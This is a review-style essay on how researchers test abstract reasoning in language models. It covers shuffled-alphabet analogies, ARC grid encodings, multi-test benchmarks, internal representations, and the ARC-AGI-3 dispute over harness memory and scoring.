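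Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, made counterfactual letter puzzles by shuffling the alphabet, and GPT-3 did badly on them. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then tested this more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. Across all alphabets, including the normal one, people solved 75 percent of the puzzles, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse when letters moved and worse again with symbols. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that children could also generalize to Greek letters and symbols, while models could not.

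People's advantage was largest on the simplest puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell added puzzles that require an extra step, such as applying a rule about letters to numbers. People solved 36 percent of these and GPT-3 solved 33 percent. When these harder puzzles used symbols, people's scores fell substantially too.

### Counting or analogy

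Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had failed at counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to work out each letter's position, and language models of that period were bad at finding positions in a list. Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, and it solved about as many puzzles as people did. The version that couldn't run code solved 21.7 percent, and the code-running version did no better (22.5 percent) when told not to use code.

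One of their shuffled alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t*. In one puzzle, *qahv* becomes *qahm*, and the solver has to change *kwbf* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the positions of the letters, counting from zero. The letters of *qahv* are at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those of *qahm* are at 12, 13, 14 and 17, so the last letter moved forward two places. In *kwbf* the last letter is at position 6, and the letter at position 8 is *t*, so the answer is *kwbt*.

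This is better evidence of a latent ability than LLaMA2's retrained input layer, which might have learned part of the task. GPT-4's program only turns letters into numbers, so it contains nothing about the rule. GPT-4 also wrote the program without being told to. Webb and colleagues compare this to how people solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, provides further evidence that the difficulty was in the counting. GPT-4 failed nine of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter. It used code to measure the gap only in the puzzle it solved, and in the other nine it wrongly assumed that the letters were neighbours.

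But GPT-4 could use a new alphabet to some extent. Before setting their puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for the letter after a given one in each alphabet, and GPT-4 was right at least 99 percent of the time. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time. So GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked for it, but could seldom work out the interval between two letters. An analogy puzzle doesn't state the interval, so the solver has to do both. A critic could therefore say that GPT-4 was failing at half of the analogy itself, and that calling this half "counting" understates its importance.

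I think this criticism is partly right, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy. Once it had the letters' positions, GPT-4 still had to identify the change from 15 to 17 as the relevant one and apply it to 6. It could do that with numbers, so it lacked a way to convert the letters to numbers.

Counting can't explain all of the failures. Lewis and Mitchell also tested number grids in which the solver fills in a blank. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, which went from 81 to 79 percent. But moving the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner lowered GPT-4's score to 48 percent, while people's rose slightly, from 72 to 77 percent. In a check on a simple grid, GPT-4 could say where the blank was every time. Perhaps it does better with a blank at the end because it has learned to continue text. This would again be a problem of format,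 but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

More recent models do much better on the shuffled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them the puzzles from the 2025 reply. The table also includes GPT-4's results with code, taken from the 2024 version of that reply and based on only 60 puzzles per column.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
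|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with code | 67% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |

On the puzzles with steps of two, four of the five new models beat the 51.5 percent that people had scored. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 percent on the easier puzzles when set to reason briefly, and 99.2 percent when set to reason at length. Newer models can probably do through written reasoning what GPT-4 needed code to do.

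There are two reasons for caution about these figures. All the puzzles use one shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so the new models may have trained on it. However, GPT-4's score hardly changed when Webb and colleagues gave it a fresh alphabet. The scoring also accepts only the intended answer, even when another rule fits the example. Suppose *xklyw* becomes *xylkw*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters does the same. Given *hrqaj*, sorting produces *jrqah* and swapping produces *haqrj*, which counts as wrong.

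In the 2024 experiment, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule, including all ten of its errors at repairing a sequence with steps of two. On the same type of puzzle in 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 7 percent. Some of their errors may be reasonable answers to a puzzle with more than one solution. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, 39 percent of people's errors also followed a valid alternative rule.

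### Grids as digits, pictures and descriptions

Models can do much better or worse on an ARC puzzle depending on whether it is presented as coloured grids or rows of digits. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did substantially worse with images than the text-only version did with text.

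The gap was still there two years later. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-style puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". People solved 73 percent of them from pictures. The models got these scores, with and without the option of running Python programs:

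| Model | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The puzzles are the same in every column, so a tester who used only pictures would have badly underestimated o3's grasp of the rules. Part of the trouble with pictures was that the models often misjudged how many rows and columns a grid had. o3 used Python largely to run image-processing software that could measure the grid.

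Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that most of models' failures on picture puzzles of this kind come from perception. They note that people, by contrast, find an ARC puzzle far harder as rows of digits than as a picture. To separate perception from reasoning, they split the work into two stages. A model first describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so it can't compare them or look for a rule. Then a model gets all the descriptions and pictures and has to solve the puzzle.

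They tried this on small ARC-style grids, on the ACRE puzzles about objects that switch on a light, and on a set of line drawings. The same model did significantly better in two stages than in one. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weak model solved the puzzles, the pair did nearly as well as the strong model alone. Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and attributed about 80 percent of failures to misperceiving the pictures.

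That last figure probably overstates the role of perception because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes before reasoning. If a model misperceives a shape and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts only as perceptual. The improvement from the descriptions is stronger evidence, since it shows that some puzzles became solvable when only the encoding changed. But a puzzle that remains unsolved after re-encoding may just need a different encoding.

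### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have reached it with an unintended rule. Beger and colleagues asked the models to state the rule they had used, then judged whether it was the intended one. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer on the test.

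A change of encoding would expose the difference between the two rules. Suppose that three equal stripes have the codes 2, 5 and 8. The middle stripe is 5, which is also the second-smallest number, so both rules give the same answer. If we recolour them as 5, 2 and 8, the middle stripe is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Someone looking at coloured stripes would be unlikely to think of Claude's rule, because colours have no numerical order.

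About 27 percent of o3's correct answers to the digit puzzles came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The gap may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify about another 19 percent of the human rules. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 percent, but that is unlikely. People's rules usually mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

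Blaming a model for using the order of the numbers also seems a little unfair when the tester supplied numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they received digits, and nobody has tested this. They object to treating a high score on digit puzzles as proof of humanlike abstraction, and the examples support their objection.

On the picture puzzles, o3 with access to Python stated the intended rule 40.0 percent of the time but produced the right grid only 29.2 percent of the time. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. So accuracy underestimated the models' grasp of the concepts with pictures, whereas it overestimated it in the other encoding. This conclusion assumes that the models used the rules they stated. The researchers checked a set of cases and found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of them, whether or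 not the grid was correct. That supports the assumption, although a model could also work out an answer in one way and then describe a different rule that fits it.

Testers can also look for shallow rules by giving more test inputs, without asking for explanations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs instead of the usual few. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

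If the model either had a reliable rule for a puzzle or had none, it would solve all ten inputs in about 63 percent of the puzzles and none in the rest. If its successes were independent, with a 63 percent chance each time, it would solve all ten in only about 1 percent. The real result is in between, so the model seems to have a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others. A test with a single input per puzzle would have given the same 63 percent score without showing this difference.

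### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than produce the next answer. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a benchmark. It takes an ARC puzzle and its examples, and tests a model in five ways. For the rule "copy the largest shape", which I used earlier to explain ARC, the model would have to:

- write a program that applies the rule to any grid;
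- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much;
- draw an input that would produce a given output, such as a blue plus sign.

The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. This favoured the models, because several had probably trained on these puzzles. The three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the normal way. But the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests ranged from 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles, that share was 1 to 8 percent.

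Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an 85 percent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 percent of the time if the tests were independent. Beger and colleagues calculated this baseline for each model, and every model beat its baseline, since a model that passes one test on a puzzle is more likely to pass the others. The ranking of the models is more informative, because it reveals a difference that the ordinary score hid. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the ordinary puzzles by 73 to 63 percent, but Kimi passed all five tests on 39 percent of the puzzles and MiniMax on only 21 percent.

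To check whether variety mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent for one kind of test repeated five times. Variety therefore helps, but repetition alone would have exposed most of these failures.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program but then gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. This low agreement follows almost automatically from how they selected the cases, because an answer that breaks the true rule must disagree with a program that expresses it. The important finding is that a model can write down a rule correctly and still get other questions about it wrong.

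Even this may not mean that the model failed to reuse a rule it had. Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples every time, and it could easily find the rule in one conversation and miss it in the next. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both. Researchers could test reuse more directly by asking all five questions in the same conversation, after the model has stated its rule. It would also help to know how ordinary people do, because for the new puzzles the researchers only checked that at least one colleague other than the author could produce the normal answer.

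### Evidence from inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents a rule separately from the symbols in a puzzle, so Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B. They recorded it just after the model had read the three examples in each puzzle, then compared puzzles in sets of three. Two puzzles in each set required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and the third required a different one. In a middle-to-late layer, the activity was more similar for the two matching puzzles 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the earliest layers, the activity was instead more similar for puzzles with similar layouts.

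Puzzles that share an operation may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar visual features. The figure fell only slightly, to 72 percent. The model seems to encode something about the operation beyond how the puzzles look. But this is a correlation, and Mondorf and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles. A model can represent that a puzzle involves recolouring without representing which objects to recolour. That would fit with how rarely the same model solved all ten inputs.

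Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went further by intervening in the models. They studied patterns like "ga-ti-ga", in which the third item repeats the first, and "ga-ti-ti", in which it repeats the second. They describe three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Heads in early layers replace each token with something like a variable, so that "ga" becomes "A" and "ti" becomes "B". Heads in middle layers predict the next variable from the earlier examples. Heads in later layers then look up the token that variable stands for.

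Yang and colleagues tested whether these heads cause the model's answers by copying the heads' activity from a run with one pattern into a run with the other and checking whether the answer changed to match. This is the same kind of evidence that came from altering the Othello network's record of the board, and it supports the claim that a language model can abstract a rule from the particular symbols. But patterns of repetition are among the simplest abstract rules. We can't tell from this experiment whether a model uses the same mechanism for a shuffled alphabet or an ARC grid, where it first has to work out what the items are.

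### Whether encoding is part of abstraction

These attempts to separate encoding from reasoning assume that the two are separate. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, doubt this. They discuss a well-known theory that people make analogies by matching the structure of one situation to that of another. The theory assumes that something else has already divided each situation into objects and relations, but Shanahan and Mitchell argue that the best way to represent a new situation depends on what it is compared with. They quote the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who calls seeing the world as distinct objects "an *achievement* of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

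In one letter puzzle, *abc* becomes *abd*, and the solver must decide what *iijjkk* becomes. Reading it as six letters gives *iijjkl*, while reading it as three pairs gives *iijjll*, which most people would probably find more satisfying. *iijjkk* alone doesn't determine which reading to use. The pairs are attractive because *abc* has three parts, so the solver has to compare the strings to decide how to encode them. Hofstadter and Mitchell built an early program for such puzzles that constructed its description of each string and the mapping between them together.

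This is a serious problem for the strongest version of the perception argument. If choosing the right objects is part of finding the rule, then a tester who supplies the objects has done some of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues partly avoid the problem, because their model describes each picture before it sees the others. The descriptions help even though they can't depend on comparing the pictures, so a general-purpose description must often be good enough for those puzzles. But the researchers told the model to look for features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. They knew that those features mattered in these puzzles, and a system facing an unfamiliar kind of problem would have to work out for itself which features matter.

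The credit a system deserves for solving a re-encoded puzzle therefore depends on who re-encoded it. GPT-4 turned the letters into positions without being told to, so the whole solution was its own, including the step that critics say is part of abstraction. If Webb and colleagues had printed the position under each letter, the same score would have shown only that GPT-4 could find the rule in a sequence of numbers. Testers could report scores for both versions. A model that succeeds only with the printed numbers can handle the rule but can't yet find a suitable encoding, while one that fails even with them probably struggles with the rule.

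## ARC-AGI-3 games and the dispute over test software

Grid puzzles and letter puzzles come with examples, so the solver only has to find a rule in evidence someone else has collected. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to collect the evidence by acting. The best AI models scored half a percent or less at first, and by November several scored above 97 percent. Much of this rise came from better models, but some came from changing the software that connects a model to the games. That change led to a dispute about what the low scores had measured.

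### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press any of five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, the games require only core knowledge, as the grid puzzles do, and avoid conventions such as green for "go".

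In an invented game of this kind, the screen shows two red blocks, some grey walls and two white patches. The player presses a key, and both blocks slide left until they hit something. Another key sends both up. The player guesses that each block has to stop on a white patch, then works out how to use a wall to hold one block still while the other moves.

The paper lists four abilities that the games test, and this one needs them all:

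- *exploration*, here pressing keys to see what happens;
- *modelling*, or working out that the blocks slide together until something stops them;
- *goal-setting*, or guessing that the white patches matter;
- *planning and execution*, or finding a sequence of slides and revising it when a block ends up in the wrong place.

The older grid puzzles mainly tested modelling, because they came with examples and the goal was always to produce the right output.

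The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical check, they asked whether a single program could solve two of their games while being at least 50 percent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Suppose each solution takes 200 lines. If one program of 200 lines can solve both games, they are too similar. But if the two solutions share 80 lines, the joint program needs 320, so the games pass despite the considerable overlap.

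ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games, and 55 fully private games. Anyone can play and study the public ones. The paper calls the private games significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Either way, the sets differ in difficulty, so a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on another.

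### Scoring against people

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, meaning only that at least two testers finished each one. It used the same standard for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

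The score for a level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system took. The baseline is the median among the people who finished that level. At launch it was the second-best player's count, but a single lucky run could then make a level look easier than it was, so the foundation switched to the median in April, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

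If the baseline is 30 actions and a system takes 40, it scores (30/40)², or 56 percent. If it takes 60, it scores 25 percent. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median, so a system that finishes a level just before the cutoff gets 4 percent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves, so a system that completed every level but always needed 60 percent more actions than the baseline would score 39 percent overall.

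Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The score is closer to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency than the percentage of grid puzzles solved is, because it falls when a system needs more experience within the game. It still does not account for what the system knew beforehand.

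### What the model could remember

When ARC Prize published its paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.5 percent. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize.

Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had settled an old mathematical conjecture and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the *harness*, the software that gives a model its observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

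ARC Prize's harness kept Sol's replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. The record still showed which keys Sol had pressed and any brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid at one character per cell, so in a long game Sol lost the moves from which it had learned the rules.

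OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the record. *Compaction* replaces a record that gets too long with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so we can't tell which mattered more.

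Some coverage compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness. The estimated score for the average human tester is a better comparison because it is also for the public games. Sol still scored about ten points below that estimate, so memory wasn't its only problem.

### Near-perfect scores

Independent developers had already gone further on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three of their systems from July 2026:

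- baseline1, by Sergey Rodionov, scored 99.0 percent. It writes a Python program that simulates the game, checks the program, and uses it to plan.
- Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, scored 99.9 percent. Any rule it proposes has to reproduce everything that has happened so far before it may spend a move on that rule.
- Tycho, by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, scored 100 percent. It keeps one long conversation for each game and can have a second component build a simulation.

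In August Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels.

These results show what existing models could do with a good method, but they are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new games. Developers could study the public games for as long as they liked. ARC Prize even released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying people's moves. Bedi's agent also carries its notes on a game from one run to the next (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026, *Continual-ARC*), whereas each human tester got one attempt.

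The semi-private games had no such problem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly cleared them in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores with two harnesses. The "standard" one is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features to preserve a model's private reasoning between moves and to compact long records. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned:

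| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The human testers earned $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

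The bottom row of the table complicates OpenAI's explanation. The adapter raised the score by more than 61 points even though the model did no private reasoning that could be lost. So the adapter must help in some other way too, perhaps by preserving more of the game's history. Astra may also have done some thinking in its visible replies. ARC Prize could find out by turning on the adapter's features one at a time.

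OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and many reports compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's score on that harness, 62.7 percent. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

Later models show the same gap between the two harnesses. Most of these figures come from Faisal and the rest from ARC Prize's table of results:

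| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness behind Fable's 97.7 percent, but it was presumably an adapter, since the model scored 81.2 percent without one. The three models are within three points of each other with adapters but more than thirty points apart with the standard harness, where Fable leads.

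The contest entries run on limited hardware and score considerably lower. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56 percent on the fully private games, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The planned successor, ARC-AGI-4, will concentrate on what its designers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without a new idea. ARC Prize also concedes that the ARC-AGI-3 games are simpler than the real world, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every game has a definite end.

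### Special handling or ordinary memory

At the launch, Chollet defended testing models with one short prompt and no specially built software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* summarises his argument that a general intelligence should be able to solve any new task independently. Ordinary people play these games without instructions or tools, so on this view a system that needs hand-crafted help is relying on the intelligence of whoever provided it.

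ARC Prize had some evidence for this. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with and without the harness. The paper concludes that neither perception nor the format of the interface was holding the models back, and that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

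However, the Duke harness apparently did carry over to TR87, which is not one of the three games the paper names as the researchers' targets. According to the paper, the harness lets the model write code to search the record of its own earlier moves. This restores memory without giving the model a strategy for TR87. The 97.1 percent score is therefore some evidence for OpenAI's statement four months later that the models had been losing what they learned, though the failure on BP35 shows that memory alone was not always enough.

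Chollet's own comparison with people also supports OpenAI's complaint. The testers in San Francisco had no instructions, but they remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is worse off than they were, and more like Henry Molaison playing a game too long for him to remember how it began.

The standard harness tests skill at keeping notes as well as skill at the games, so a low score could come from a lack of either. A defender of the harness can answer that the model is allowed to write notes, since ARC Prize's prompt includes the line, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A sensible player with a failing memory would write down everything that mattered, and Fable's 81.2 percent shows that a model can do well under these conditions. But the prompt in the paper doesn't mention that private reasoning will disappear,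 and OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Sol had little indication that its reasoning would be lost.

Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the games, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He also admitted that using different settings for different developers makes comparisons less even.

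ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness compares models on the same minimal interface. The adapter measures how well a model plays with the kind of memory its developer built for it. The adapter score is the better measure of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games, because the standard score also depends on how well it plays without its earlier thoughts.

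### Memory or human knowledge

Chollet's rule separates two kinds of harness. A harness that keeps a model's earlier reasoning contains nothing about the games. It would be just as useful for repairing software or planning a journey, and it gives the model only what came from the model's own play. At the other extreme, ARC Prize's replay program contains the winning moves and would be useless in any other game.

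Many harnesses fall in between. Retrodict requires a rule to explain everything so far, which is good advice for any scientist and includes no facts about a particular game. But a person chose that requirement, in a contest where testing rules carefully saves moves. In Chollet's terms, it adds to the system's prior knowledge. A tester could estimate how much such advice helps by leaving the harness unchanged, running it on games its designer has never seen, and comparing the results with those from a harness that supplies only memory.

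Adding human knowledge doesn't always help. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools hurt its system in an earlier round of the contest. The team preferred a light, general harness and credited its gains to better models and to using images as well as text.

The dispute has mostly concerned help that outsiders can see. ARC Prize can read a harness, but it can't inspect all of a commercial model's training data. Its paper warns that a developer could generate many similar games and train on them, which would make the private games less new to the model. The published scores don't rule this out. Such training would contribute much more human preparation than a setting that preserves the model's reasoning, and it would raise the score with both harnesses.

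### Which system adapts

Astra's weights were the same in both of ARC Prize's conditions and did not change during play. If the system under test is the weights alone, nothing adapted to the games. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent leads to a similar conclusion, since it generally excludes frozen policies. But the record of the game, including Astra's own reasoning and notes, grew during play, and the weights produced different outputs as it did.

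The system that adapts is therefore at least the weights together with a memory, and some systems include more. Frieder's contest entry trains no weights on the test games. Its agents try out ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files survive when the model's context fills up. Without them, the rules would have to be worked out again each time. The entry scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard.

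TNW says that an assembled system scored 99.9 percent, while the product on sale is a model. This is a useful warning to anyone who buys access to Astra and connects it to software that discards its reasoning. But the 62.7 percent score also came from an assembled system, because a language model can't press a key without software to show it the screen and pass on its reply. Whoever writes that software also has to decide what the model will remember.

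Astra had the same weights when it got both scores, so its failures with the standard harness can't be due to a lack of the ability it showed with the adapter. On this point, the result is clearer evidence than the retraining of LLaMA2's input layer, because the adapter changed no weights and supplied no answers.

Sol's result is harder to interpret because restoring its memory tripled its score but left it at 38.3 percent. Sol may have lacked some of the ability the games require, or it may have needed a better form of memory. Results from outside harnesses suggest that the software still caused at least part of the problem. Bedi's agent reached 100 percent with a GPT-5.6 model, although that agent could practise.

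### Keeping what was learned

Every ARC-AGI-3 game is a fresh start, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent gets better at unfamiliar games after playing fifty of them. In November 2026, Lenton and colleagues released Continual-ARC to test whether agents keep what they learn and reuse it later. It has versions for all three generations of ARC, but the main results use the oldest puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, for which programs can generate any number of new grids that follow a given puzzle's rule.

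An agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, and its appearances can be about thirty puzzles apart. The grid is new each time, so the agent can reuse a rule it has learned but not an earlier answer. The agent sees a label that identifies the rule. It loses one point for each worked example it requests and each wrong answer, and 16 points if it never solves the puzzle.

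To measure what memory contributes, the researchers compare each agent with a copy whose memory they wipe before every puzzle:

share saved = (cost with wiping − cost with memory) / cost with wiping

If the wiped copy spends 8 points a puzzle and the agent with memory spends 6, memory saves 25 percent. After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and give it new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and then 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, got these results:

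| What carries over between puzzles | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the agent chooses to keep | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it has bought | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The agent gained nothing when it chose its own notes, but storing the examples it had paid for saved more than a third of the cost. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 25 percent on familiar rules with its own notes, less than the 44 percent it saved by storing examples.

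GLM had difficulty partly because it often didn't see the rules it had written down. It had a rule for every puzzle, but its harness showed it only six notes at a time and picked them before the next puzzle was known, so GLM received the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. A tester who looked only at GLM's spending might have wrongly concluded that it hadn't learned the rules. When the researchers told GLM to write a program for each rule, check it, save it and reuse it, the saving rose to 74 percent. With the same advice, GPT-6 Luna saved between 62 and 72 percent in three different harnesses. The models could use a good method for remembering, but they needed a person to suggest it.

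None of the notes or programs measurably helped with new rules, even though all the rules draw on the same 160 basic operations. Qwen did improve on new rules when the researchers changed its weights. Between puzzles, they trained a small addition to the weights to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had reached. Notes that GLM wrote for Qwen didn't measurably help with new rules, so GLM's guidance alone doesn't explain the improvement.

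Part of what Qwen learned in this way was how to use the agent software. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with that software and 31 with a much simpler program, so the agent software was lowering its score. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 with the agent software. Learning to use the software could explain a rise to about 31, and the rest probably reflects better puzzle-solving.

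Lenton and colleagues tested mostly small models on the easiest generation of puzzles, and their training method needs a stronger model to imitate. Astra might write much better notes than Qwen, and might find in them the operations that different games share. To test this, someone could give Astra fifty new games in a row, once with its notes kept between games and once with them wiped after each game, and compare how many actions it needs in the last ten games.
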